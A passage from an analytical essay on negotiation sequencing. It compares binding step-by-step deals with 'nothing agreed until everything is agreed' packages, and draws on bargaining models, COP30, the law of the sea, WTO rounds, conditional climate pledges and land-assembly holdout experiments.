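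A theorist who modelled only the final agreement would have predicted 30, 20 and 30, because every other complete deal that reopens the clinic leaves someone worse off. That prediction is right if the village can promise the repair last, but wrong if the authority refuses to deal with anyone until the village has made that promise. Either way, the agency can't use the prediction to decide which promise to leave until last.

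The village is vulnerable because its promise is unconditional. Each entry in the table is either 0 or 1, so the village cannot promise to repair the building only if supplies get through. A defender of the final-agreement view could object that real parties would write that condition into the contract. This objection is stronger where someone can enforce such a contract than where the repair has to come first.

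### The poison pill

A deal's immediate gains can mislead a party. Benac and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a poison pill. Two parties can reach a shared goal worth 30 to each if each promises one action. The proposer offers to do its part but asks the partner for one more promise, worth 10 to the proposer and −25 to the partner.

| | Proposer | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
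| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared goal only | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shared goal with the added promise | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Under the acceptance condition, the partner compares two forecasts: V_m(C) if it rejects the offer and V_m(C ⊕ Δ) if it accepts. The shared goal is good for both parties, so the partner may well be able to reject this offer and reach the same goal later without the added promise. In that case V_m(C) is 30 and V_m(C ⊕ Δ) is 30 − 25 = 5, so the partner should refuse. A partner who compares the offer with its present payoff instead sees a gain of 5 and accepts. Accepting would lower its payoff by 25 relative to refusing. It would also lower the total from 60 to 45, because the added promise harms the partner more than it helps the proposer.

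How safe it is to refuse depends on who proposes last, which is easy to check from the rules of the game. With only the two parties and two goals, a partner who has the last turn will offer the shared goal alone, and the other side will agree because 30 is better than nothing. The partner can therefore reject the bundle at any earlier point without risk.

If the original proposer has the last turn, it will offer the bundle again, and the partner will take 5 rather than nothing. The proposer will therefore turn down the shared goal alone at every earlier turn, since it can get 40 by waiting. The partner's continuation value is then only 5, so it loses nothing by accepting the bundle at once, though 5 would be a bad deal if it could get 30 instead.

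The clinic example is stronger evidence than the poison pill that a model needs binding steps, because the village's trouble begins after it commits to one deal and before it sees the terms of the next. The poison pill example shows why a party has to look ahead, but a single deal settles everything in it, and two parties exchanging non-binding offers up to a deadline would face the same choice.

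### Do the steps bind anyone?

All of this assumes that no promise can be withdrawn, which is a rule Benac and colleagues set for their game, not one taken from the data. The "real negotiation data" in their paper's title are position papers from an exercise in which participants played the parts of countries. A language model turned these position papers into lists of what the players wanted and could offer, which produced games with 22 parties and 45 goals.

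COP30 fits that rule badly. Countries have not brought the conference's draft rule on voting into force, and Chronicle.lu's *COP30 climate summit deadlocked as EU rejects draft deal* notes that its deals need consensus. Any determined party could therefore hold up the text until the closing session. Delegates made no promises to act on 17 November. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 November 2025*, they commented on a summary note, and the Presidency undertook to revise it and invited written submissions.

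The drafts also kept changing. The first, on the second Tuesday, listed three options for a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels, including having no text on it. Friday's draft called for efforts to triple adaptation finance by 2030, but by Saturday the date had changed to 2035, as Carbon Brief reports.

Even long preparation gave the parties little protection. Experts had spent two years reducing some 10,000 possible indicators of progress on adaptation to 100. Late in the second week, the Presidency put forward its own list of 59. A group of South American countries complained that these indicators did not come from the experts' list and that countries had not helped draw them up. If the experts' work had been a series of binding steps, the Presidency could not have replaced it in a few days.

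The decisions at COP30 became binding when the conference president brought down his gavel. *COP30 ends with delicate Belém Political Package amid last-minute drama* (Chatterjee and Raman, 2025) reports that he adopted them as a package and that several countries then objected to the indicators, some complaining that he had ignored their earlier requests to speak. After a suspension of more than an hour, he told them that a gavelled decision counts as adopted. He offered further work on the indicators in 2026 but did not reopen the text. This looks much more like a package agreement than a chain of binding deals.

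Humanitarian negotiators may well settle matters one at a time, but often nobody can enforce what they settle. Ma and colleagues describe unarmed people negotiating with armed groups and relying on humanitarian principles and international law that sometimes mean little to the other side. As a result, the negotiators constantly reassess and renegotiate. One recalled gunshots during a meeting, after which it no longer seemed wise to put the local guards in charge of security. Being able to drop that term was an advantage, so a model in which every promise is permanent would misdescribe the talks.

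### What can hold a promise in place

Supporters of modelling the steps reasonably reply that a step can be hard to undo even if no court will enforce it.

Some steps are hard to undo because the resources have already been used. Once the village has repaired the building, it can't get the labour back, whatever the authority does next. The table of promises therefore suits completed actions better than promises to act. This matters most when one side has acted and the other has only promised to. If an agency delivers food today in return for safe passage next month, a model that switches both entries to 1 at the same moment overstates what the agency has secured.

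Concern for their reputation can also lead negotiators to keep a promise. One person Ma and colleagues spoke to described drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before either would discuss the substance, because the counterpart needed to feel trust first. Someone who then breaks a promise loses trust that took a long time to build, but this deters only those who expect to need the relationship again.

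Public positions and earlier decisions seem to have had an uneven effect at COP30. In consultations on 17 November, the EU, the UK and Canada urged others to keep to "agreed language", meaning wording from past decisions. The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Switzerland, opposed any mention of tripling adaptation finance because it saw this as an attempt to renegotiate the finance goal agreed a year earlier. Past bargains evidently mattered, but the final decision still included the call to triple adaptation finance.

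Carbon Brief reports that 82 countries condemned the first draft because they wanted a firmer call for a fossil fuel roadmap. Observers told the outlet that Saudi Arabia called any targeting of the energy sector "off the table" in Friday's talks. The countries that had condemned the draft gave way, and the all-night talks ended with fossil fuels left out of the accord and covered in what Cyprus Mail's *COP30 climate talks in Brazil reach tentative deal, sources say* (2025) calls a side text from the host.

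An adopted decision does not guarantee action either. In 2021, countries agreed to double adaptation finance to $40 billion a year by 2025. The UN Environment Programme found that developed countries provided $26 billion in 2023, $2 billion less than in 2022. A model that switched an entry to 1 when the 2021 conference adopted the goal would therefore have counted money that had not been provided.

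Steps can also change a result without binding anyone, by changing what people believe. A table of promises misses this because it doesn't record what delegates think other delegates will accept. In the closing hours of COP30, the Presidency reportedly told negotiators that countries stood "80 for and 80 against" a fossil-fuel roadmap, so consensus was impossible. Carbon Brief's *Leak casts doubt on COP30's informal list of fossil fuel roadmap opponents* examines the list behind that figure. The list placed 14 countries on both sides. It also counted as opponents all 42 members of the least-developed countries group who were present, although the group told Carbon Brief that it did not oppose the idea. Nobody can say whether a correct list would have changed the outcome, since the countries that did object could still have blocked consensus.

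The argument holds even if a party can withdraw a promise, provided it would lose enough by doing so. Suppose the village could withdraw its promise to repair the building before starting work, but would lose c in trust. When the authority demands the warehouse, the village ends with −c if it refuses and withdraws, and with −5 if it gives in. If c is less than 5, the village will refuse. The authority foresees this and asks for nothing extra, so the village can safely promise the repair first. If c is more than 5, the village would give in, so it will refuse to promise the repair first, just as it would if the promise were unbreakable. To decide whether a step belongs in the model, a modeller has to compare what a party would lose by going back on it with what the next party could demand.

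## The case for binding nothing until everything is agreed

Under the rule "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", the village in the clinic example could safely offer the repair first. If the authority then asked for the warehouse as well, the village could take its offer back.

Negotiators who follow the rule still work through subjects one by one, but anyone can reopen a finished text until the last day. According to *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008), the rule required members in the Doha Round of trade talks to negotiate every subject in parallel and conclude them all together, and no new trade rule was to enter into force for one member before it did for all.

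A common justification, given by a Canadian trade official in remarks published by openparliament.ca, is that each country gives some things and gets others, and can't tell whether the exchange is acceptable until it has seen all of it.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over farm trade and banking. Getting its own way on farm trade is worth 80 to A and 20 to B, and getting its own way on banking is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. Halfway terms are worth half as much, no deal on an issue is worth nothing, and neither country can pay the other in cash.

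If they close each issue separately, Nash's rule settles each one at the halfway point. On farm trade, for instance, A gets 80x and B gets 20(1 − x), and the product is largest at x = 1/2. A ends up with 40 from farm trade and 10 from banking, for a total of 50, and B also gets 50. If they negotiate the two issues together, A can have its way on farm trade and B on banking, which gives each of them 80.

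If B tries to reach the better result in two binding steps, it gives way on farm trade first and hopes that A will give way on banking in return. A then has its 80 whatever happens next, so it bargains over banking as a separate issue and gets half of that too.

| Procedure | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue closed separately | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B gives way on farm trade first, and this binds it | 90 | 40 | 130 |
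| One package | 80 | 80 | 160 |

B foresees this and won't go first, so they are back at 50 each. If nothing binds until the end, B can safely give way on farm trade, because it can take the concession back if A then asks for half of banking. This is what negotiators mean when they say the rule protects those who concede early and stops others from taking a gain and leaving.

Wolfe suggests that something like this happened in world trade. In the 1990s, governments reached agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology outside any round. Supporters of these agreements had what they wanted, and Wolfe thinks the Doha Round may have struggled partly because they were no longer pressing negotiators.

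With three or more parties, a trade may need all of them at once. If A wants access to B's market, B to C's and C to A's, no two of them can make a deal without the third. Wolfe argues that even a set of two-country tariff bargains would have to be concluded at the same time, because every country has a different set of trading partners.

The Program on Negotiation's *Value Creation in Negotiation* gives the same advice for ordinary business talks. It warns that discussing issues in phases can separate issues that people could have traded against each other, and recommends that anyone who still negotiates in phases bind nothing until everything is agreed.

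Experiments with small groups support this part of the case. Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman published studies of three-person groups in 1988 and 1989, and Weingart, Bennett and Brett studied four-person groups in 1993. Participants role-played negotiations over several issues that mattered more to some of them than to others. Groups that considered the issues together generally reached agreements worth more in total than groups that took them in sequence. The experiments are evidence about finding trades, but they didn't test the drawbacks of leaving every issue open, because no group had to wait years for a package or get a parliament to approve it.

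### The law of the sea

Two UN conferences, in 1958 and 1960, failed to agree on how wide a country's territorial sea could be. A third opened in 1973 with a far longer agenda. In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh counts 25 agenda items and 164 participating states, and gives the size of the agenda as one reason the conference lasted until 1982.

The UN General Assembly had decided that the problems of the oceans were too closely connected to settle separately. The agenda included fishing, the continental shelf, deep-seabed mining, and access to the sea for landlocked countries. A landlocked state and a coastal one had little to offer each other on any single item, but they could trade concessions on one item for concessions on another.

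According to the United Nations (2014), the conference wrote the package deal into its procedures, along with a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until it had exhausted all efforts at consensus. It could declare those efforts exhausted only by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which had to include a majority of the states at that session. Other states therefore could not easily accept a state's concessions and then outvote it on the one subject it cared about.

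At first the package also gave everyone a reason to wait. At the 1974 session in Caracas, delegations would not move in one area without movement in others. They were also sure there would be more sessions, so they put off the hard choices.

The conference then changed how it drafted. In 1975 the chairmen of the three main committees each wrote a single text on their committee's subjects, and they were free to choose among existing proposals or write their own. The texts were not binding, but a delegation that disliked a clause now had to persuade the others to change it. From 1977 the conference's officers would revise the combined draft only if a change already had broad support. The conference kept its package together by making provisional terms hard to change, rather than by leaving everything open until the last day.

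Consensus still failed. In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote and voted against the convention, which passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The convention allows almost no reservations, so states that joined could not choose among its parts. On the first day, 117 states signed it.

The convention entered into force only in 1994. Kikugawa notes that in that year states amended its deep-sea mining rules, which the United States and other industrial countries had opposed. By November 2014 the convention had 166 parties. The package produced a nearly universal treaty, but one major party would not accept it as a whole, and the others had to reopen part of it.

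### The Uruguay Round

Trade negotiators adopted the single undertaking after the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, which ended with separate codes that countries could choose whether to join. Wolfe writes that many people thought this had fragmented the trading system and let some countries enjoy the benefits without taking on the obligations.

The next round began in Uruguay in 1986 and eventually had 123 participants. Its opening declaration used the phrase "single undertaking", but accounts differ on why negotiators adopted the idea. According to one, it was a way to get around a group led by Brazil and India that wanted to keep services out of the main talks. According to another, American negotiators took it up seriously only in 1990, when they began to consider how to close the round without repeating the Tokyo result.

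At the end of the Uruguay Round, each country had to accept or refuse the whole agreement that created the WTO, with 17 trade agreements attached. Developing countries took on rules about intellectual property and investment that they may not have wanted, and in return industrial countries accepted new limits in areas such as textiles and tropical products. The package also changed domestic politics in Europe and Japan, where business associations lobbied for the whole deal, including the farm reforms, because they wanted the parts on services and intellectual property.

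A veto over the package protects a country only if that country can do without a deal. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) argues that trade rounds open with bargaining under formal rules that treat members as equals, but close with strong states using power from outside those rules. The resulting consensus can be lopsided and may leave some members worse off than before. In Nash's terms, a country with a poor disagreement point will sign almost any package that improves on it slightly, and binding nothing until the end does not improve the disagreement point itself. Many people came to see the Uruguay bargain as unequal, and disputes over carrying it out slowed the launch of the next round.

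### Doha and the agreements taken out of it

That next round was Doha, which ministers launched in 2001 and planned to finish by 1 January 2005 but have never concluded. On 30 November 2026 the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Norway's ambassador had said more bluntly in October, "Are we stuck? Yes" (Trade β Blog, *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026).

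Critics blame the single undertaking for letting a dispute over one subject hold up all the others. Wolfe disagreed, writing in the round's seventh year that members had started separate talks on agriculture and services in 2000, before the round existed, and that those talks had made no progress. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks farm subsidies would be easy to settle alone. But Wolfe also expected the rule to make a final agreement possible, and eighteen years later members have still not reached one.

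The rule that nothing binds until everything is agreed always had an exception. The Doha declaration, as quoted by Third World Network, allowed members to put early agreements into force, either provisionally or permanently, and to count them later when judging the overall balance of the negotiations. Members have used this kind of exception for two subjects.

Members took trade facilitation, which means simpler customs procedures, out of the package first, and ministers agreed on it in Bali in December 2013. India held up the legal text in July 2014 because it wanted firmer assurances about its public food stocks, and members adopted the text that November after India received them. The agreement has been in force since February 2017. The chair of the farm talks has planned a special session on food stocks for January 2027. As a defender of the package would have predicted, the members who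 cared most about customs have had a binding agreement for almost ten years, while India is still negotiating for a permanent settlement on food stocks.

The fisheries talks took longer. Members adopted a partial agreement in June 2022, and it entered into force on 15 September 2025, when two-thirds of them had accepted it. The WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* calls it only the second multilateral agreement in the organisation's history. It covers subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks. To reach agreement, members left out the wider subsidies that lead to too many boats and too much fishing.

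WTO members kept a link between the two parts. South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) describes an unprecedented clause that ends the first agreement unless members adopt comprehensive rules by 15 September 2029. The chair wants to begin negotiating over a text in early 2027, and governments hope to finish by mid-2028, but Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) quotes an observer who calls the prospects dim.

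The clause is a compromise between an early binding deal and a package. Members get the easy part now and lose it if they never settle the hard part. This puts pressure only on those who would miss the first agreement. Peter Ungphakorn reports in *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (Trade β Blog, 2026) that 42 members, with almost 20% of the world's sea catch, have not ratified the agreement and so are not bound by it. Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, is one of them. If the agreement lapses, these countries lose whatever they gain from others' restraint, but they have no obligations to escape and no investment in compliance to protect.

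Taking some issues out of the package has not restarted talks on the rest. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration, and the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) describes a move towards agreements among coalitions of willing members.

### The price of waiting

The Doha record is a reason to add time to the example of A and B. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value with each year of delay. The package that gives each of them 80 is then worth 52.5 today if it takes four years and 47.2 if it takes five. Closing the two issues separately now would give each of them 50, so they should prefer the separate deals if the package would take five years. They should also prefer them if they think an immediate package has less than a 62.5% chance of success, because 0.625 × 80 = 50.

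Bargaining theorists disagree about the package mainly because they make different assumptions about delay, information and the offers parties can make. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* compares the package with dividing the issues into groups and negotiating the groups one after another or in parallel. It proves that neither side can do better than with the package, however they group the issues.

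Fershtman (1990), in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, studies two players who take the issues in a fixed order and disagree about which matter most. The order can change the result, so each player has a preferred agenda and may bargain over it. The outcome can also be inefficient, even though the players receive nothing until they have settled every issue. Postponing the payoffs is therefore not enough to secure the trade, and the players must also be able to negotiate the issues together.

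In later models, such as Inderst's *Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (1998) and Lang and Rosenthal's *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?* (2001), the players choose which issues to discuss. Lang and Rosenthal conclude that in realistic settings it can be sensible to make an offer on only some of the issues. A strict package rule, which requires every offer to cover every issue, may then harm one party or both, even if they know everything about each other.

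In *The Game of Negotiations*, Busch and Horstmann (1999) give a reason to prefer early deals when one side knows more. A seller has two goods. Both sides know that the buyer values good X at 1, but only the buyer knows whether it values good Y a lot or a little. A buyer who values Y only a little can show this by settling X first, on terms generous to the seller, and leaving Y for later. A buyer who values Y highly would lose too much from the concession and the delay to do the same, so the seller believes the signal and accepts a lower price for Y.

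The buyer loses less by signaling if the sale of X goes through at once. Suppose the buyer gains 0.4 on X in the first round and 0.2 on Y in the third, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a gain by 0.9. With immediate sales, the buyer gets 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.562. If both sales must wait for the third round, it gets 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486. Busch and Horstmann find that all parties prefer immediate sales whenever the buyer would signal under either rule.

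Their model leaves out the main attraction of the diplomats' rule, though, which is that negotiators can go back to an earlier issue and offer something new on it, often to get past a dispute over the current one. In both versions of the model, a price is final once the other side accepts it, so the version with delayed sales has the disadvantage of waiting without this freedom.

### Promises with conditions

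Without waiting for a complete package, a party can also protect itself by promising to act only if others do. Trade negotiators do this on a small scale. In the Uruguay Round, groups of countries abolished tariffs in certain sectors on the understanding that the participants accounted for more than 70% of world trade in those sectors.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general version for cutting emissions. Each country publishes a schedule of what it will do for each level of effort by others. A fixed procedure then finds the largest set of actions that satisfies every schedule at once, so no country has to move first, and each must do at least its part.

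Their simplest test case has two identical countries. If country i cuts its emissions by a fraction mᵢ, its payoff is

0.64 − 0.3mᵢ² + 0.18(m₁ + m₂).

The middle term is the cost of the country's own cut, and the last is its benefit from both countries' cuts. A country that considers only itself stops at 30%, where one more unit of cuts costs as much as the 0.18 benefit it receives. Counting the other country's benefit as well doubles the benefit per unit and raises the best cut to 60%.

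| Cuts by the two countries | First country | Second country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0.721 | 0.721 | 1.442 |
| 60% and 30% | 0.694 | 0.775 | 1.469 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1.496 |

If the first country promises 60% unconditionally, the second does best by staying at 30%, and the first would have done better to promise nothing. If each instead promises 60% on condition that the average is at least 60%, the second no longer gains by staying at 30%. Offering less than 60% would release the first country from its promise, so both would return to 30% and the second would get 0.721 instead of 0.748.

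In theory this works for any number of countries, as long as each wants the others to do more and finds its own effort costly. The stable results are exactly the ones that no group of countries could improve on by itself. The computer evidence is weaker. Programs that learned by trial and error ended with a total of about 1.47 in the two-country game, about halfway between no cooperation and the best result. Results from a fuller climate-economy model were mixed, and Heitzig and colleagues chose not to rely on them. They suspect the learning method was at fault.

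They suggest that parliaments could pass such schedules as ordinary laws, without a treaty. In their example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne for every two cut worldwide, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. Together they would cut 34, which meets every condition, so all four must act.

But without D, the others could reach at most 26. B and C are then free of their promises, A has nothing to match, and everyone's obligation falls to zero. Countries can guard against this with a second, smaller offer. If B and C had also promised to cut 5 each if the world total reached 15, A would still owe 10, and the three would cut 20 in total.

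The danger is real because a parliament can amend its own law. Heitzig and colleagues count this as an advantage because a country in recession could lower its offer, and the others' obligations would adjust automatically. But an offer that a country can lower on its own is not a fully binding commitment. The condition protects the other countries from doing their share for nothing, but it does not stop D from leaving.

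## Does the order of deals change who gains?

When the developer paid cash for each of the two plots, the second owner earned 50 and the first only 25. When the developer instead promises each owner a price that it will pay only if it buys both plots, and nothing else changes, the first owner earns more than the second.

### The two plots with conditional payment

The calculation again starts with the second purchase. By then, the developer has promised the first owner a price of p. If the second talks fail, the developer owes nothing and all three parties get zero. If they succeed, the first owner gets p, and the developer and the second owner split the rest equally, getting (100 − p)/2 each.

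At the first purchase, a price of p gives the owner p and the developer (100 − p)/2. Each extra unit for the first owner reduces the developer's gain by only half a unit, because the second owner loses the other half. Under Nash's rule, they agree on the price that maximizes the product of their gains, p × (100 − p)/2. That product is zero at p = 0 and p = 100 and peaks midway, at p = 50. The first owner therefore gets 50, and the second owner and the developer get 25 each.

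| Terms | First owner | Second owner | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-way agreement | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Cash for each plot | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Payment only if both sell | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The advantage moves because a conditional price comes out of the 100 and leaves the developer and the second owner only 50 to share, whereas cash already paid leaves them the full 100. With three plots, the first, second and third owners get 12.5, 25 and 50 under cash payment and 50, 25 and 12.5 under conditional payment. The developer gets 12.5 in both cases.

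This reversal depends on Nash's rule. With cash, maximizing the product of the gains gave the same result as splitting the gain equally, but here it doesn't. If the first owner and the developer insisted on equal gains, everyone would get 33.3. Miceli and Segerson also get equal thirds when the developer can cancel earlier purchases, but their calculation has the first pair take the second price as given, even though a higher first price would lower it. Consistent with the 50 and 25, Swope and colleagues' theoretical predictions give the first seller an advantage under conditional contracts and the second seller an advantage under unconditional ones.

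With conditional payment, the project that failed when each owner valued their plot at 40 also goes ahead. The three parties share a gain of 20 in the same proportions as before, so the first owner gets 50, the second 45 and the developer 5. Miceli and Segerson show that a right to cancel, or an option to buy at a fixed price, removes the holdout problem for any number of plots.

### Contracts that shift gains from the later party

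The first pair can agree on more than a conditional price. Suppose the developer promises the first owner 98 on completion, and the first owner pays the developer 48.5 on signing. The promise leaves only 2 to share in the second talks, so the second owner gets 1, even though the project is impossible without the second owner's plot. The developer and the first owner finish with 49.5 each.

Marx and Shaffer (2007), in *Rent shifting and the order of negotiations*, ask which of two sellers a buyer should negotiate with first when contracts can shift gains in this way. If the efficient result is to buy from only one seller, the buyer does at least as well by starting with the other.

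An invented example shows how this can work. A buyer needs one machine, worth 100 to it. One maker can build the machine for 40 and a second can build it for 20. The buyer first signs a contract with the higher-cost maker, with a price of 40 and a cancellation fee of 20. This guarantees the buyer a gain of 60, so it will switch to the lower-cost maker only at a price of 20 or less, which just covers that maker's cost. If the buyer switches at 20, it still gains 60, and the higher-cost maker receives the cancellation fee without building the machine.

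If the buyer had started with the cheaper maker, its fallback would have been to deal with the more expensive one and take half of a gain of 60, or 30. A deal with the cheaper maker creates a gain of 80, which is 50 more than that fallback. The buyer would get its 30 plus half of the 50, for a total of 55. This is less than it gets by starting with the more expensive maker, even though it doesn't want that maker's machine.

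When the efficient result is to buy from both sellers, Marx and Shaffer find that the buyer prefers to start with the weaker bargainer. This is probably because the first contract limits what the second seller can earn, so the buyer loses less to a tough seller who goes second. In a companion paper, *Break-up fees and bargaining power in sequential contracting*, they find that the first seller earns more when the second is a stronger bargainer. The same is true in the machine example. If the cheaper maker could claim the whole gain of 80 from an unprotected buyer, the buyer would have more to gain from protection, and the more expensive maker's fee would rise from 20 to 40.

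All this relies on the fee staying where it is. If the cheaper maker demands 25, the buyer will turn back to the dearer one, which then has to build a machine for 40 and sell it for 40. The dearer maker would rather cut its fee and let the buyer go. Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, tested contracts with such fees in the laboratory. When people could renegotiate, the first sellers proposed the lowest fee more often, and the later entrants offered their highest price more often. (Fees like this can also shut a rival out entirely.)

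### Strong and weak sellers

In the original cash example, it should not matter to the developer whether it meets the tougher owner first or last. Suppose one owner always takes a quarter of the gain from a deal and the other always takes three quarters. The developer keeps three quarters of the 100 in one deal and a quarter of what remains in the other, so it ends up with 18.75 in either order.

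But if each owner values their plot at 40, the order can decide whether anything gets built. If the developer deals with the tougher owner last, the second plot costs 85. That leaves only 15 for the first plot, whose owner won't sell below 40, so the developer never starts. With the tougher owner first, the second plot costs 55 and leaves 45, slightly more than the 40 needed for the first plot, so the project can go ahead.

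Krasteva and Yildirim, in *Payoff Uncertainty, Bargaining Power, and the Strategic Sequencing of Bilateral Negotiations*, similarly conclude that, for a buyer of two complementary objects with uncertain payoffs, the order matters only when some worthwhile trades can fail. They advise the buyer to start with the weaker seller if the two differ enough in bargaining power, and with the stronger if both are tough. In the land example, by contrast, the developer knows every value and should start with the tougher owner even though the two differ a lot. Whether to begin with the "harder" or the "easier" party, as Sebenius put it, therefore depends on what the contracts allow and on what the buyer knows when it signs the first one.

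### Keeping the order secret

The second owner can demand a higher cash price because they know the developer has already bought the other plot. In *Fooling all of the people some of the time*, Noe and Wang (2004) study a buyer who negotiates privately and can choose the order of the deals at random. If the sellers' goods are worth much more together than apart, the buyer can do better this way than with a fixed order or public negotiations.

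Suppose a coin toss in each meeting decides who names a cash price, which the other side can only accept or reject. If everyone knows the order, the last owner gets 100 after winning the toss and nothing after losing it, for an average of 50. The developer expects to pay that 50 later, so the first owner can ask for only 50 after winning the toss, and averages 25. These are the same shares as before.

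If the developer instead picks the order at random and tells nobody, an owner who asks for 100 sells only if the developer has already bought the other plot, which is true half the time. The most an owner can ask and be certain of selling is 66.7, because the developer then expects to pay 33.3 for the other plot, for a total of 100. A certain 66.7 is better than an even chance of 100, so both owners ask for 66.7 when they win the toss. On average, each owner receives 33.3 and the developer keeps 33.3 instead of 25.

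The gain disappears if the two owners talk to each other. It also varies with their strength. Noe and Wang find that the buyer does best with less uncertainty about the order when the sellers are tougher as a group. Developers often hide more than the order. Miceli and Segerson mention that private developers use secret buying agents to disguise how much land they need.

### Waiting to be last

So far the developer has decided who comes first. If the owners can refuse and wait, cash payment gives each of them a reason to let the other sell first. Suppose each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal. An owner who could get 25 now, or 50 after the other has sold, gains by waiting up to six rounds (50 × 0.9⁶ is 26.6). If each round takes off only 1%, the limit is 68 rounds. Both owners can make this calculation, and while they both wait, the developer closes no deals.

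Cai (2000) showed that this kind of delay can occur even when everyone knows everything relevant and no one makes a mistake. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, one player bargains with each of the others in turn and buys their consent with binding cash contracts, in a game with no final round. When the players are patient, they can take a long time to agree. The delay can grow quickly with the number of players, and a large group may never agree.

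The result assumes that the parties sign cash contracts one at a time and that their strategies depend only partly on past play. Chen and Luo (2008) analysed a bargaining game with the same kind of contract and also found an equilibrium with delay, but they found that every efficient division in which nobody is worse off than without a deal is an equilibrium too. The theory therefore explains how well-informed people could end up waiting for each other, but it doesn't predict that they will.

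### Holdout in the laboratory

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a laboratory game in which an exchange needed the agreement of several people. The versions varied in bargaining procedure, number of rounds and cost of delay. Holdout was common under every procedure, and on average it raised the earnings of those responding to offers. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds, and less aggressively when delay was costly. Nearly all the exchanges eventually went through when the players had more than one round.

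Later experiments mostly fit this picture, though their failure rates vary widely. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) reviews earlier land-assembly games with several rounds and reports failure rates from 0% to 41.4%, with an average of 8.7%. The review in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) gives an average of 9.8% and a maximum of 59.4%.

Winn and McCarter objected that in most earlier designs, a seller had a cost of selling and got nothing from keeping the land, so sellers could earn money only by holding out for a high price. In their own experiment, sellers kept the value of their land if they didn't sell. One buyer made private offers to two sellers at the same time, for up to five rounds, and owed nothing unless both accepted. Each extra round cost everyone 5% of their earnings. The players knew only their own values, and in about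 a third of cases the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer.

In a second version, the buyer could purchase a less valuable substitute plot from someone else. In a third, the buyer could force a sale, and the two sides then spent money on a contest over the price, much as they would in court. Winn and McCarter observed 45 negotiations of each kind.

| Version | Sellers who refused a profitable offer | Available gains lost |
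|---|---|---|
| Two sellers only | 22.6% | 18.1% |
| With a substitute plot | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| With forced sales | 4.3% | 18.6% |

Delay caused more than 80% of the losses in the first version. Winn and McCarter argue that sellers were not mainly to blame, because 60% of buyers' final offers were below the amount that would have maximized the buyer's expected profit. That benchmark comes from a single-round game, and they concede that they can't predict the best play over several rounds, so some of the low offers may have been sensible. Still, nine worthwhile projects failed in this version, and in four of them no seller had turned down a profitable offer.

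Competition also helps when contracts are unconditional. Isaac, Kitchens and Portillo (2016) found that letting a buyer choose between sites more than doubled the rate of successful assembly.

The evidence on conditional contracts is mixed. Swope and colleagues found less delay and fewer failures with them than with unconditional contracts. In Collins and Isaac's *Holdout* (2012), a buyer dealt with four sellers who could message each other. Their appendix reports that making the contracts conditional had no significant effect on the buyer's earnings. Sellers also colluded more when contracts were conditional. Most of the sellers' messages about group strategy were about the order in which they would sell, particularly who would go last.

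Under a conditional contract, an owner who agrees to sell gets nothing if too few others do. In an experiment described by Marginal Revolution, researchers addressed this weakness by promising a bonus to owners who agreed to sell if the project then failed. An owner who stayed out could earn more than one who sold, provided enough of the others agreed. In the second half of the sessions, owners made 35% more sales with the bonus than without it, and almost twice as many projects succeeded.

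Most of these studies measure how often people hold out and provide little evidence on whether it is better to deal early or late. The exception is the experiment by Swope and colleagues, in which the first seller had an advantage under unconditional contracts, a result that fits the theory poorly. Under conditional contracts, the first seller did not have the advantage they expected. Perhaps buyers who have already spent a lot resist paying a high second price. The experiment had only two sellers, full information and no cost of delay, so it provides little basis for advising a real landowner.

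### The case that order matters little

A defender of the outcome-level view can accept the arithmetic and reply that the order matters only when people are impatient or contracts are poor. It hardly matters in Suh and Wen's chain of two-party sessions once the parties are very patient, and it can't matter in the land example if all three parties sign one agreement.

Patience alone doesn't settle whether the order matters, though. In Cai's model, the central player pays cash along the way instead of sharing out a common total, and patience reduces the loss from waiting for a better position. Being able to write any contract doesn't settle it either, if only two of the parties sign. The contract with the price of 98 is more elaborate than a cash sale, yet it makes the order matter more. The defender's argument works best when everyone affected can sign, or when the deals already made leave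 nobody with a worse fallback in the next talks.

Records of land purchases can't easily show whether the order of deals affects prices, because the developer usually chooses whom to approach first. If developers leave the toughest owners until last, late sellers will get high prices even if going last has no value. A public agency that buys many sites could avoid this problem by randomly choosing the order of the talks and, separately, whether it pays cash or pays only on completion. If the order matters, cash prices should rise from the first owner to the last and conditional prices should fall, whereas if it doesn't, the average price will be the same in every position. The agency would also have to count the sites it failed to assemble, since an order that produces high prices may also stop projects from starting.

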